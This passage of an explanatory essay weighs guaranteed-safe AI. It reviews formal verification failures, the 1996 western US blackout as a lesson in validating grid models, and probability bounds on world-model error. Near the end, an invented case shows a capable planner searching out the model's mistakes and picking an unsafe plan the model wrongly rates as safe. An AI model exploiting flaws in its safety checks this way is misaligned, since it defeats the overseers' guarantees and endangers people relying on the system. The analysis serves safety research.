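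Hatfield-Dodds finds these concessions frustrating because advocates call the approach feasible for closed, well-understood domains, but argue that it matters because the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI system could do. This is a reasonable case for the narrow applications, but it provides no guarantee against the risks that come from an AI system talking to people.

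### Can AI write the missing models?

Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models. Ammann expected it to help with both, and expected AI assistants to draft models for human experts to audit. They were both right about proofs. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software and proved everything the proof tool required of it.

Models have turned out to be harder. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on their first attempts at turning descriptions of situations into formal world models. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed an automatic check that they were well formed, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their structure averaged 0.366. The language models tended to add things to games that the description did not support, such as an extra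 level of bidding, and to leave things out of open-ended situations. Errors like these change which outcomes an AI system can reach or reverse in the model, and a correct planner cannot make up for them.

An exact match is a strict test, and some of the differences may be harmless. It is more worrying that the results of checklists about a model's meaning barely changed when its structure did. Only a comparison with the reference exposed the errors, and a new field has no reference.

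*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI agent learn its world model from experience, together with a measured error, and correct the model as it goes. This would be an advance over a black-box simulator with no stated error, but an error measured in familiar situations may understate the error in unfamiliar ones. Even when a model predicts well, faulty observations, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) notes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works.

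### Trusting the certificate too far

A certificate may make matters worse if it leads people to stop looking for errors. Makers of cryptographic software have argued about this. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification missed in two libraries from the company CE Labs. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi complains that users could not easily tell which code the proofs covered.

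Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied on the makers' behalf that they always explain what they verify, against which specification and on what assumptions, but they began revising their documentation that week to make this clearer. They also wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputed this the same day in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

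The specification can be wrong too. The AI agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* wrote a version of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. Their code always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. Every proof succeeded because the specification contained the same mistake. Someone found the error by running the larger sizes on examples with known answers.

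These cases show that errors can remain despite a proof, but they are weaker evidence on whether people become less careful when they see a certificate. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) cites research on automation in which plausible pictures led people to trust a system too much, and warns that the same could happen as operators are increasingly shown predicted futures and safety certificates.

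Proponents reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions and that theirs at least writes them down. There is some evidence that writing them down helps. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026), researchers wrote formal specifications for code that many other programs depend on. They found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities but did find missing safety annotations and comments that misstated what the code required. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that if a specification treats the wrong part of a system as trusted, the proof will confirm the mistake, but that writing a specification forces people to state whom and what they trust earlier than they otherwise would.

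Dickson also points out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication to tie a certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. These measures could show that nobody has swapped the software, but they would not reveal a sensor that has come loose since the inspection.

So the reply about explicit assumptions holds for people who read them. A minister or a customer may see only the word "guaranteed". One commenter who works on the approach thinks the name is a misnomer if the approach is just one imperfect layer of protection among several.

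### If the grid is the easy case

Ammann names electrical grids as a good use for guaranteed-safe AI. A sceptic can use the same example to argue against the approach. Engineers know the physics of a grid, have instruments all over it, and have recorded its behaviour for decades, yet their models have still been wrong enough to contribute to blackouts. Models of society should do worse, because economists and sociologists have no equations of similar quality, and the people they study may change their behaviour when they learn what a model predicts.

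This argument is convincing about accurate prediction but less convincing about guarantees, because grids differ from many AI applications in important ways. Blackouts are also a biased sample. Operators rely on limits from their models every day without incident, so we can't tell from a list of failures how often the models are wrong.

Grid planners usually want a best estimate, since a pessimistic model wastes capacity. A guarantee can use a coarse model that errs on the side of caution, but only if we know which assumption is the cautious one. For the tank that people pour water into by hand, assuming more water is always cautious because the danger is overflow. On a grid, a fast voltage control can help a generator survive a fault and also weaken the damping of later swings, so neither a strong setting nor a weak one is always the cautious assumption.

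Software suits formal proof better than the grid does, because a program's meaning is exact and a proof can cover every input within its scope. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts an attempt to break a verified compression program by feeding it unusual inputs. According to results jmason.ie (2026) quotes from the post, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program itself. The two bugs found were outside the proof, one in underlying software that the proof assumed to be correct and the other in behaviour that nobody had specified.

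Even software loses this advantage when it deals with something outside itself. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) examines payment software in which a shop assistant's cancellation could overtake the charge it was meant to cancel, so that the customer could still pay. Whether this can happen depends on the order in which an outside payment company handles the two messages, which the company's documentation does not specify. The modellers assumed the worse order. A test on the company's trial system led them to reclassify another of their seven findings. The outside company plays the part of the physical world here, except that its trial system is available for testing at any time.

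The grid is also harder to model than its physics suggests, because so many plant owners supply parts of the model that some errors come from outdated files and wrong settings. A company that builds one factory and writes its world model could avoid much of this, but anyone modeling an economy could not, because the model would depend on far more people, most of whom have no duty to report anything.

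The favourable case is therefore strong evidence against a guarantee that needs an accurate model of society, but much weaker evidence against a guarantee for a compression program or for a machine that makes only the DNA sequences on a list.

### What nobody could assure in 2025

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) states that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". The document came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Bengio helped plan it and Dalrymple contributed to it. It states that formal verification gives a 100 percent guarantee "given specified assumptions", and that current models and methods do not allow strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

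They are no more confident in testing, the main alternative. They write that current tests cannot rule out that a system has a given harmful ability or behaviour. Sceptics who prefer testing therefore cannot offer strong assurance either.

Song and colleagues also cite Ashby's law, which holds that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. A simple model is therefore unlikely to be enough for supervising an AI system that acts freely in society, unless the supervisor can forbid most of what the system might do. They still recommend research on guarantees, and note that guarantees could cover just some modules of an AI system, which would leave less for people to control.

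## The case for trusting a model only after it reproduces recorded events

A blackout on August 10, 1996 led power engineers in western North America to take a position between those of the proponents and the sceptics. They kept using their grid model because they had no other way to set limits on power flows, but they no longer trusted it just because each utility had supplied the data for its own equipment. The model had to reproduce measurements of a real event, and even then they would trust it only in conditions like the ones measured. NERC later warned that a model that matches the recordings of one event may not apply once grid conditions change.

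### From a sagging line to a divided grid

Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, reconstructed the blackout from recordings. All three worked for the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that controls most of the high-voltage lines in the Pacific Northwest. August 10 was a hot Saturday in a year of plentiful water, and a lot of cheap hydroelectric power was flowing south to California over three alternating-current lines, known as the California–Oregon Intertie, and a direct-current line to Los Angeles. Few generators were running on the lower Columbia River, near the northern end of both routes, partly because the dams were letting water past their turbines to help young salmon reach the sea.

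At 15:42:37 a line near Portland carrying 1,300 megawatts sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to other lines, loading some to as much as 115 percent of their rating, and voltages fell. The grid held for five minutes. Then two smaller lines failed, and at 15:47:37 the generators at McNary Dam, which had been supporting the voltage, began to disconnect because of a fault in the protection of their *exciters*, which control a generator's voltage by feeding current to its rotor magnets. All thirteen generators disconnected, and power began to surge back and forth between north and south, with each swing lasting about four seconds.

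An automatic control system replaced the lost power, mostly from dams further up the Columbia, and this loaded the weakened lines even more heavily. The swings grew until 15:48:52, when relays disconnected the Intertie. The western grid split into four parts, and 7.49 million customers lost a total of 30,390 megawatts.

Engineers usually give damping as a percentage, $\zeta$. For lightly damped swings it is related to the $\sigma$ in the earlier equation for a surge by $\sigma = 2\pi\nu\zeta$, where $\nu$ is again the number of swings per second. If $\zeta$ is negative, the swings double in size every

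$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{2\pi\nu\,|\zeta|}$$

seconds. From the recordings, Kosterev and colleagues estimated that the damping was close to zero at first. Once the automatic control had acted, it was −2.66 percent at 0.242 swings per second, so the swings doubled about every 17 seconds. Just before the separation it was −7.62 percent at 0.217 swings per second. The doubling time was then about 7 seconds, or one and a half swings.

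The same grid had been well damped that morning. Hauer and Dagle report that when a large resistor at Chief Joseph briefly drew power from the grid at 10:52, the swings that followed had a damping of 8.4 percent, well above the 4 percent that western engineers regarded as the danger threshold. After a line failed at 14:52, damping was 3.7 percent. Validating a model against the morning's recording would have revealed little about its accuracy that afternoon.

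### The standard model shows a stable grid

The western utilities pooled their data in a standard model kept by the Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC), the region's reliability council. The flow to California on August 10 was within the limit that several utilities had calculated only weeks before, after another blackout on July 2.

To test the standard model, Kosterev and colleagues set a simulation to the conditions just before the last minute and a half and replayed the recorded failures. They wanted to learn why the grid became unstable and which reinforcements would help, so the simulation did not have to match every small fluctuation in the recordings. They checked whether the simulated swings had the right frequency and damping at each stage, and whether the direct-current line went from steady to oscillating power as it had in reality. They also compared the average voltages,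 flows and frequency, and the timing of the swings in different parts of the grid.

The simulation reproduced almost none of this. The simulated grid was stable, and its swings soon died away. The voltages did not sag, and the direct-current line delivered constant power. After the loss of the McNary generators, the frequency dropped only 60 percent as far as it had in reality. In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of Powertech Labs put the standard model's damping at 8.1 percent. With that damping and their figure of about 0.28 swings per second, the swings would have halved in size every five seconds.

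The model was not the only reason the operators missed the danger. *Bonneville/Western U.S. Power Outage* (1997), a House Committee on Resources hearing record, includes the council's investigation of the blackout. The investigators found that Bonneville had not adequately studied what would happen if the 1,300-megawatt line failed, although a similar failure on July 13 had overloaded a parallel line. Such a study would have shown the overloads even with the standard model. But it would probably have shown the swings dying away, because they did so when Kosterev and colleagues simulated all the failures that occurred.

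### Five corrections

Kosterev and colleagues then changed the model in five ways. The standard model of the direct-current line had one converter station at each end, with very simple controls. The real line had two converters at each end, one with old mercury-arc equipment and one with newer electronics, and their controls behaved differently. Each time the voltage swung low, the old converters in Oregon reached a limit and lost control of the current. They regained it when the voltage swung high, so the line's power began to swing too. Bonneville's engineers built a detailed model of all four converters that reproduced this behavior.

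Kosterev and colleagues also added the automatic control that had replaced the lost power, which simulations of this kind usually leave out. In the standard model, large steam turbines responded to the falling frequency by producing more power at once, but a real boiler may take minutes to supply the extra steam. When the researchers blocked this response, the simulated drop in frequency came very close to the recorded one.

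For the lower Columbia, the modelers added the controls that limit how much a generator can support the voltage. Some of these additions were specific to that afternoon. Two gas-fired plants near the river were running in a mode that restricted their voltage support, and an operator at a third plant had intervened to reduce it. These details made the reconstruction more faithful but would not help predict the next event, when the operators might do something else.

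The simulated grid still had more damping than the real one, so Kosterev and colleagues changed the loads last. The standard model treated demand in the Northwest and Canada as constant-current loads. They replaced these with a mixture that included electric motors, reasoning that on a hot Saturday people would be running air conditioners in the cities and irrigation pumps in the countryside. This correction is the most open to doubt, because they made it to close the remaining gap and estimated the mixture rather than measuring it.

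The corrected model met all four of their criteria. The damping and frequency of the voltage swings are given below, and the doubling times are calculated from the formula above.

| Stage | Recorded | Corrected simulation | Doubling time, recorded and simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 per second, 0% | 0.247 per second, 0% | No growth |
| After the automatic control acted | 0.242 per second, −2.66% | 0.237 per second, −2.62% | 17 and 18 seconds |
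| Just before the separation | 0.217 per second, −7.62% | 0.208 per second, −6.35% | 7 and 8 seconds |

The largest gap, at the last stage, may come from the measurement rather than the model. Hauer and Dagle give a damping of −6.3 percent for the final seconds, almost exactly the simulated value. The damping of a swing that lasts only a few cycles is hard to measure, so even a closer match would have been weak evidence for the model.

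NERC reports that it took nearly a year to reconstruct the grid's steady state before the event and another six months to match the recordings. That timeline is hard to reconcile with Kosterev and colleagues having submitted their paper in July 1997, but even by then, explaining 75 seconds of the event had taken most of a year.

### A second model that fits the same blackout

The main weakness of this method is that a model adjusted until it fits one event may fit for the wrong reasons. The engineers at Powertech showed that this could happen by reproducing the growing swings with a different model. Their model had no motors and treated much of the demand as constant-power loads, which drastically reduces damping.

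The two models led to different advice. In Powertech's model, the swings would have grown even if voltages had been much healthier, and adding equipment to support the voltage at John Day Dam only moved the damping from −3.2 to −2.7 percent. Powertech's remedy was to adjust the *stabilizers*, controls that use a generator's exciter to damp swings, at just three plants in southern California. Kosterev and colleagues replied that, in their own simulations, adding voltage support at John Day and one other site and shortening the electrical distance between north and south could have prevented the blackout. A utility that chose the wrong model could have bought equipment that would not have prevented the next blackout.

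Kosterev and colleagues defended their model as more realistic. They objected that Powertech had chosen its loads to produce negative damping, regardless of what people were running that day, and had changed a setting of the direct-current line from 5 to 9 degrees with no physical basis. They wrote that a good fit to one condition "may not be a good fit for other conditions".

When models fit equally well, it is sensible to choose the more realistic one, and western engineers had needed to do this before. Hauer and Dagle recall that in 1977 they estimated some generator properties from a test with the Chief Joseph resistor. They found a good match with physically unrealistic values, and later an equally good match with realistic ones. But realism did not settle the dispute over 1996, because the motors were also a plausible guess.

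The recordings also did not establish whether the direct-current line had made the swings worse. Kosterev and colleagues had argued that it had, citing the relative timing of the swings. Hauer and Dagle point out that the recording system could delay one channel by as much as half a second relative to the next. At 0.23 swings per second, that is more than a tenth of a swing, or about 41 degrees, which they considered close to the timing differences the argument relied on. They left the role of the direct-current line open.

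Thirty years later, the diagnosis draws on both accounts. Trudnowski (2026), in *Thirty Years after 1996*, describes the event as a classical instability of the swings between generators, made worse by heavily loaded lines, low voltages and exciters at their limits. Better-tuned stabilizers at key plants might have prevented it, as Powertech had argued. Trudnowski also credits the model's close match to the recordings to better modelling of the direct-current line, the automatic control, the steam turbines and the loads. In 1996, however, engineers had no synchronised measurements from across the grid to show which generators were swinging against which. They knew of two north–south patterns of swinging and mostly thought the slower one was more troublesome. They now think the faster one is, and they have since found an east–west pattern that they didn't know about then. So a model could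 closely match the 1996 recordings while its builders misunderstood how the whole grid tended to swing.

Anyone deriving a safety guarantee from a fitted model has the same problem. If two models fit the recordings but the system is safe in only one of them, the fit is no reason to trust that one over the other. The verifier would have to show that the system is safe in both.

### How the corrected model did on later events

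A stronger test is to reproduce an event that nobody used to correct the model. A candidate occurred on the western grid on August 4, 2000, when power swings between north and south were slow to die away. According to NERC, engineers could reproduce it only after several more changes, most notably to the stabilizer data. They also wanted to check the assumption about motors. For simplicity, they gave loads throughout the West the same share of motors and adjusted that share until the simulation matched the events of both August 1996 and August 2000. *An interim dynamic induction motor model for stability studies in the WSCC* (Pereira, Kosterev and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting model, which keeps the old description for about 80 percent of the load and represents the rest as a standard motor.

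So August 2000 became a second event to fit and no longer counted as an independent test. A single motor share that fits both events is better evidence than a mixture tailored to one, but it is still not a successful prediction.

By the early 2000s, engineers had recordings from many sudden losses of generation, and the real frequency still fell further than the simulated one. The correction to the simulated steam turbines had removed this error for August 10 but evidently not in general. In May 2001, the engineers switched off the automatic control throughout the western grid and deliberately disconnected generators at the Grand Coulee and Hoover dams. They learned that many plants, especially in the south, did not respond to a falling frequency at all, while others responded and then quickly returned to their previous output. They used past recordings to identify how each plant behaved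 and added this to the model.

When three nuclear units at Palo Verde in Arizona disconnected in June 2004, the corrected model's simulation matched the recorded frequency reasonably well. This is the model's best result, because the correction was made before the event. However, while the voltage was low, the simulated Palo Verde generators supplied nearly 50 percent more reactive power than the real ones. NERC attributes this to how the simulation programs treated magnetic saturation in generators, an error that comparing frequencies could not have exposed.

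Even the good match in frequency did not last. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) reports that the western model did not closely predict the frequency after Arizona lost 1,700 megawatts of generation in July 2012. Engineers had to recalibrate how the model represented the plants' response.

Modeling 20 percent of the load as standard motors worked well for slow swings but badly for short circuits that make home air conditioners stall. Stalled air conditioners draw so much current that the voltage can stay low for several seconds, but the simulated voltage recovered instantly. *Development and Implementation of Composite Load Model in WECC* (Kosterev, Wen and colleagues, 2015) describes the replacement, which represents four kinds of motor and has more than 120 parameters. Engineers set some of these parameters by testing real air conditioners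 in laboratories. The new model reproduced the swings of August 2000 better than the conventional load model, and it also matched several recorded cases of slow voltage recovery in southern California.

But the new model could not reliably predict how many air conditioners would stall, and it tended to predict worse outcomes than actually occurred. WECC, the council's successor, therefore adopted it in two phases. From 2014 the standard studies used the model on the assumption that no air conditioner stalls, and WECC planned to add stalling once the model had matched enough real events. Because engineers required this match before they trusted the model, they left out a danger they had been recording since the 1980s. A safety guarantee would have to assume that air conditioners stall until someone showed that they do not.

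### Sending less power while the model was in doubt

On August 12, two days after the blackout, the western utilities cut the limit on the California–Oregon Intertie from 4,800 to 3,200 megawatts until they completed further studies. NERC reports that the limit on the direct-current line fell from 3,100 to 2,000 megawatts, and that successfully validating the model was one of the key conditions for restoring both limits.

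Nobody could have diagnosed the model in two days, and the council's investigators gave more immediate reasons for the lower limit on the Intertie. The generators at McNary had faulty exciters, and most of those at The Dalles, another dam on the lower Columbia, were idle to protect the salmon. Randall Hardy, who ran Bonneville, told the House Committee on Resources that repairs at McNary would allow a limit of 3,600 megawatts or a little more, so the cut was partly a precaution against bad equipment. The clearest case of a limit lowered because of a known error in the model came in the summer of 1997. The council's simulation program still represented the direct-current line poorly, and Kosterev and colleagues say this reduced the permitted flow by 150 megawatts.

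A lower limit can take effect long before anyone has repaired the model. Lighter flows put less stress on the grid and keep it closer to conditions in which it has run safely before. Bonneville's dispatchers adopted the same principle for daily operation. Until August 1996 they had tended to look for the cause of a problem before reducing the flow, but after that they were to reduce the flow first.

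Reducing power on the lines also left less for California, which had lost several large plants in the blackout and faced record demand in the heat. On the morning of August 12, Pacific Gas and Electric did not know whether it could supply all its customers with the Intertie limited to 3,200 megawatts. Hardy and two other officials declared an emergency and suspended the release of water for the salmon at The Dalles. The dam's output rose from about 400 to 1,200 megawatts, which gave enough voltage support to raise the limit to 3,600 for a few days. A manager at Pacific Gas and Electric put the company's continuing cost at $100,000 a day.

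Overseers who doubt an AI system's world model could likewise narrow what the system may do. They would first have to check what depends on the system, because a restriction that protects against one failure can cause another.

### Engineers go to the power plants

In another discussion printed with the 1999 paper, Hauer said that a working group of the council had reported nearly all of the errors Kosterev and colleagues corrected years earlier, except possibly for the direct-current line. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the council's working groups had made recommendations that were "approved, but not implemented". Hauer and Dagle blame this on a long decline in planning staff as utilities cut costs ahead of deregulation. They add that the planning models had overstated the danger of faster swings, at about 0.7 per second, and understated the danger of slow ones, so most engineers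 were watching for the wrong problem.

After the blackout, the council required tests of every generator larger than 10 megawatts. NERC considers the benefits indisputable, and some came just from having experienced engineers visit the plants. The engineers found models that included stabilizers that were out of service, and modern exciters modelled as a much older type. A settings check can catch such errors. The tests also measured how the generators responded, and the engineers could often retune or repair a faulty control while they were there.

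Silverstein and colleagues explain that an owner usually has to take a plant out of normal service to test it, that the test may miss the extreme conditions that matter most, and that two testing firms can produce materially different models of the same plant. Under the western rules, owners had to update the test results only every five years. Bonneville therefore began in 1999 to record how several plants responded to real disturbances and to compare the recordings with the models. It found that 60 to 70 percent of the plant owners' models did not accurately predict how the plants behaved.

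## How much model error a safety guarantee can absorb

Even a model that has reproduced several blackouts will not match the grid exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues would lower the promised probability of safety to allow for such errors, and they give a simple formula in a footnote. If a proof shows that a system is safe for $n$ steps according to its world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then the system should be safe in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

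### A small chance of error at every step

As long as the model is right, the real system behaves as the proof assumed, so it can only become unsafe after the model has been wrong at least once. The model is right at the first step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If it was right then, it is right at the second step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives

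$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{no error at } t \mid \text{no error before } t) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This figure is cautious, because many errors do no harm and a runtime monitor may catch others in time.

The multiplication works only if $\varepsilon$ limits the chance of an error given that none has occurred so far. Suppose a valve will stick on exactly one of the next 100 days, and each day is equally likely. The chance for each day is 1 percent, so the formula gives a $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent, chance that the valve never sticks. The real chance is zero, because if the valve works for the first 99 days, it is certain to stick on the last one.

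If engineers can't confirm that this condition holds, they can add up the chances of error instead. The probability of at least one error is at most $n\varepsilon$, so the system is safe with probability at least $1-n\varepsilon$. For the valve, this bound is correctly zero. The two bounds are almost equal when $n\varepsilon$ is small. At $n\varepsilon = 0.01$ they are 99.005 and 99 percent, so for a strong guarantee the condition matters much less than the value of $\varepsilon$.

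Many world models give probabilities instead of definite predictions, which makes it less clear what it means to be wrong at one step. Suppose the model gives a pump a 5 percent chance of jamming in the next hour, and the true chance is 10 percent. The predicted and true probabilities overlap by 90 percentage points for "keeps running" and 5 for "jams", a total of 95 percent. The remaining 5 percent corresponds to $\varepsilon$.

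Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that this overlap shrinks just as the footnote's formula does. If the model and the world overlap by at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every state, each step preserves at least that fraction of the remaining overlap, so the overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The simulation lemma is a standard bound on how far a system's performance in a model can differ from its performance in reality. Older proofs of it add up the differences step by step, and over a long period the total exceeds a probability of 1.

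Safety depends on every state the system passes through, not just the one it ends in. A theorem by Bian and Abate covers this case, as Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*. For any property that depends only on the first $k$ steps, the probability that it holds in the model differs from the probability that it holds in the world by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. If a tank has a 0.5 percent chance of overflowing within $k$ steps in the model, and this bound is 1 percentage point, the real chance is at most 1.5 percent.

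Nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the errors. For example, a tank might never leak in the model, while the real tank has a chance $\varepsilon$ of springing a permanent leak each hour. The probability that the real tank has not leaked after $n$ hours is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. So if the guarantee has no end date, even a tiny error can make something that never happens in the model almost certain in reality. Spork and colleagues also give a bound for tasks that end by themselves, whether in success or failure. If success becomes impossible in the same situations in the model and in the world, the chances of success in the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps. For a delivery robot that needs 200 steps on average, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 100,000 changes the chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points.

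### Three hundred years of data

Suppose a grid operator wants a 99 percent guarantee for a year, and the world model advances in steps of one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.99^{1/8760} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The model may therefore be wrong in about 1.1 hours out of every million.

The operator could try to support this figure by comparing the model with measurements, hour after hour, and finding no error. If the true error rate were $\varepsilon$, a clean record of $m$ hours would have probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher, the operator needs this probability to be at most 5 percent, which means

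$$m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon} \approx 2.6 \text{ million hours},$$

or about 300 years. A single error in the record would raise the requirement to about 470 years.

Changing the length of the step doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. With one-minute steps, $\varepsilon$ has to be 60 times smaller, but each year supplies 60 times as many steps. A 99 percent guarantee at this level of confidence always requires a clean record about 300 times as long as the period it covers. A one-day guarantee needs only about 300 days of data, which is an advantage of the time-limited deployments that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. But renewing that guarantee every day for a year guarantees only a $0.99^{365}$ probability of safety over the whole year, which is less than 3 percent.

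The calculation also assumes that the recorded hours are independent and representative of the year ahead, but on a grid they are neither. If the model is right at noon, it is probably right at one o'clock too, so the second hour adds little evidence. And most hours pass without a disturbance, so a model that is badly wrong about disturbances can go many hours without a recorded error.

Three hundred similar sites could collect 300 years of data in one year, provided their errors are independent. But suppose every site uses the same model, and the model fails at all of them in the kind of heatwave that strikes the region in one year out of ten. Each site then has a 10 percent chance of an error per year, ten times what the guarantee allows, yet there is a 90 percent chance that all 300 sites get through their year of testing without an error. Their 300 records provide no more evidence about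 heatwaves than a single site's record would. Pooling works better if the sites differ in climate, equipment and software, but the pooled data are then weaker evidence about any one site.

The same problem affects backup systems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail with probability at most $1/n$, both fail with probability at most $1/n^2$, as long as the failures are independent. Two independent sensors that each fail one time in a thousand would both fail one time in a million, but if they share a power supply, the rate could be nearly one in a thousand.

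The calculation shows that a few years of operating data alone cannot support a figure like 1.1 in a million. Most of the support has to come from knowledge of how the system works. For example, engineers can trust the equation for a spinning rotor without 300 years of records, because physicists have tested the laws behind it in many other machines. Relying on such knowledge makes $\varepsilon$ partly a matter of judgement.

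### Proving safety for a range of models

The per-step formula suits errors that occur anew each hour, such as a sensor glitch. But a wrong parameter, such as too few motors in a grid model's load, may make the model wrong all summer. For such errors it makes more sense to ask once whether the true value lies within some range, and to prove safety for the whole range, as for the tank that people pour water into by hand.

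*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) describes one of computer science's standard methods for this, the *interval Markov chain*. It divides the states into a finite number of regions and gives a range for the probability of moving from one region to another. For example, engineers might know only that a tank in its top band has between zero and a one-in-a-thousand chance of overflowing per cycle. The verifier has to assume one in a thousand, so over 100 cycles in the top band, the probability of an overflow could be as high as 9.5 percent. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to handle "imprecise" probabilities of this kind as well as ordinary ones.

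An invented example shows what such a range costs. Suppose the damping of a grid's slowest swings, in percent, is

$$\zeta = 6 - 10s,$$

where $s$ is the share of the load that consists of motors, and that the safety specification requires at least 3 percent. Engineers believe that $s$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest damping in that range is exactly 3 percent, so the verifier issues a certificate. Then, on a hot afternoon, air conditioners push the share to 0.7, far outside the range that the proof covers. Damping is now −1 percent and the swings grow.

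If the engineers widen the range to 0.7, the verifier will withhold the certificate, and they will have to run the grid differently to get it back. Suppose the lines carry 5,000 megawatts and each 100-megawatt reduction adds half a percentage point of damping.

| Range of motor shares | Lowest damping at full flow | Flow that earns a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 3% | 5,000 MW |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1% | 4,600 MW |
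| 0.1 to 0.7 | −1% | 4,200 MW |

The widest range lowers the permitted flow by 800 megawatts, even on mild days when the share is 0.2 and the grid would have been safe at full flow. The operator can calculate how much of that flow better knowledge would recover. For example, if a survey of buildings showed that the share never exceeds 0.5, the operator could allow 400 megawatts more.

If the engineers are 99 percent sure that the share will stay in the range all year, the guarantee for the year is also 99 percent, and they don't have to multiply probabilities over its 8,760 hours. They still need evidence for that confidence, and if they relied only on past yearly peaks, they would again need 300 years of records. But they can use other evidence to set a range for a physical quantity. For example, people cannot switch on more air conditioners than they own, so the number installed limits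 the share however hot it gets.

Some methods check a sample of plausible models instead of a whole range. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with a stated probability, that every *policy* (rule for choosing actions) the method selects during learning keeps its expected total cost within a limit. As the paper makes clear, the limit applies to an average, so individual runs can exceed it. If the limit is 1, a policy with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a cost of 50 and no cost otherwise is within the limit, because its expected cost is 0.5. That risk may be acceptable when the cost represents wear on a machine, but hardly when it represents a blackout.

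### A part that the model does not have

Putting a range on a parameter protects against error in that parameter only if the model includes it. Suppose the engineers in the invented example instead leave motors out and treat damping as a constant. They estimate the constant from recordings made on mild days, when the motor share was between 0.15 and 0.25. The recorded damping is between 3.5 and 4.5 percent, so they settle on 4 percent, give or take half a point. Every value in that range meets the specification, so the verifier issues a certificate, but its damping figure is wrong by 5 points on the hot afternoon.

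More recordings from mild days would make matters worse by making the engineers more certain of the 4 percent figure. Their model has no setting that would produce both −1 percent damping in hot weather and 4 percent in mild weather, so the verifier cannot find the danger by trying every setting. In 1996 the western grid's standard model overstated damping by about 11 percentage points, and it lacked an automatic control, among other things.

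The engineers could add a blanket allowance for whatever they have left out, but it would have to be at least 5 points to cover the hot afternoon. With a 5-point allowance, the lowest possible damping is −1 percent every day of the year, so the verifier would never certify full flow. A model that includes motors would allow full flow whenever measurements show a motor share of 0.3 or less, and restrict it only on other days. Nobody would know to choose 5 points, also, without having recorded a hot afternoon or thought about motors.

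Sometimes a model omits something that no error allowance could cover. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped under its chassis and drove on, dragging the person. Allowing a wider range for the speed or position of pedestrians on the road would not have helped if the model could not represent a person under the car.

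### A planner that searches for the model's mistakes

So far the errors have occurred by chance, but an AI system that uses a model to choose its actions can make them far more common. In another invented case, a planner looks for the most profitable way to run a grid, and 10,000 unsafe plans would earn more than any safe plan because they overload the lines. The model has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly classifying each of these plans as safe, independently of the others. On average ten of them will look safe, and the chance that none will is less than one in 20,000. The planner chooses the most profitable plan that looks safe, so it will almost certainly choose an unsafe one.

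The chance of a dangerous choice would have been about 10 percent with only 100 tempting plans to consider. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the better planner is more likely to choose a dangerous plan because it searches more thoroughly. A model that was accurate enough for a weaker AI system may therefore be unsafe to use with a more capable one.

The $\varepsilon$ in the footnote must therefore hold for the actions the system chooses after consulting the model, so an error rate measured on typical actions is not enough. An error limit that holds for every state and action avoids this problem. So does a proof over a range of models that includes the true one, because a plan that is safe in every model in the range is safe in reality, regardless of why the planner chose it. If the true model is outside the range, the planner may exploit the error by choosing a plan that is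 safe in every model in the range but unsafe in reality.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that practically every model that is not equivalent to the truth is *exploitable*, meaning that it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The proof assumes that the system can vary its policy freely, but the result holds even if the system considers only nearly optimal policies. When a policy can be adjusted by any amount, some small adjustment will improve the result in the model and worsen it in reality, unless the same small adjustments are always improvements in both.

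Many of these reversals will be too small to matter, so the paper also works out how large they can be. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones in any single step, $h$ the effective number of steps the system plans ahead, and suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points. The model and reality cannot then disagree about two policies by more than about

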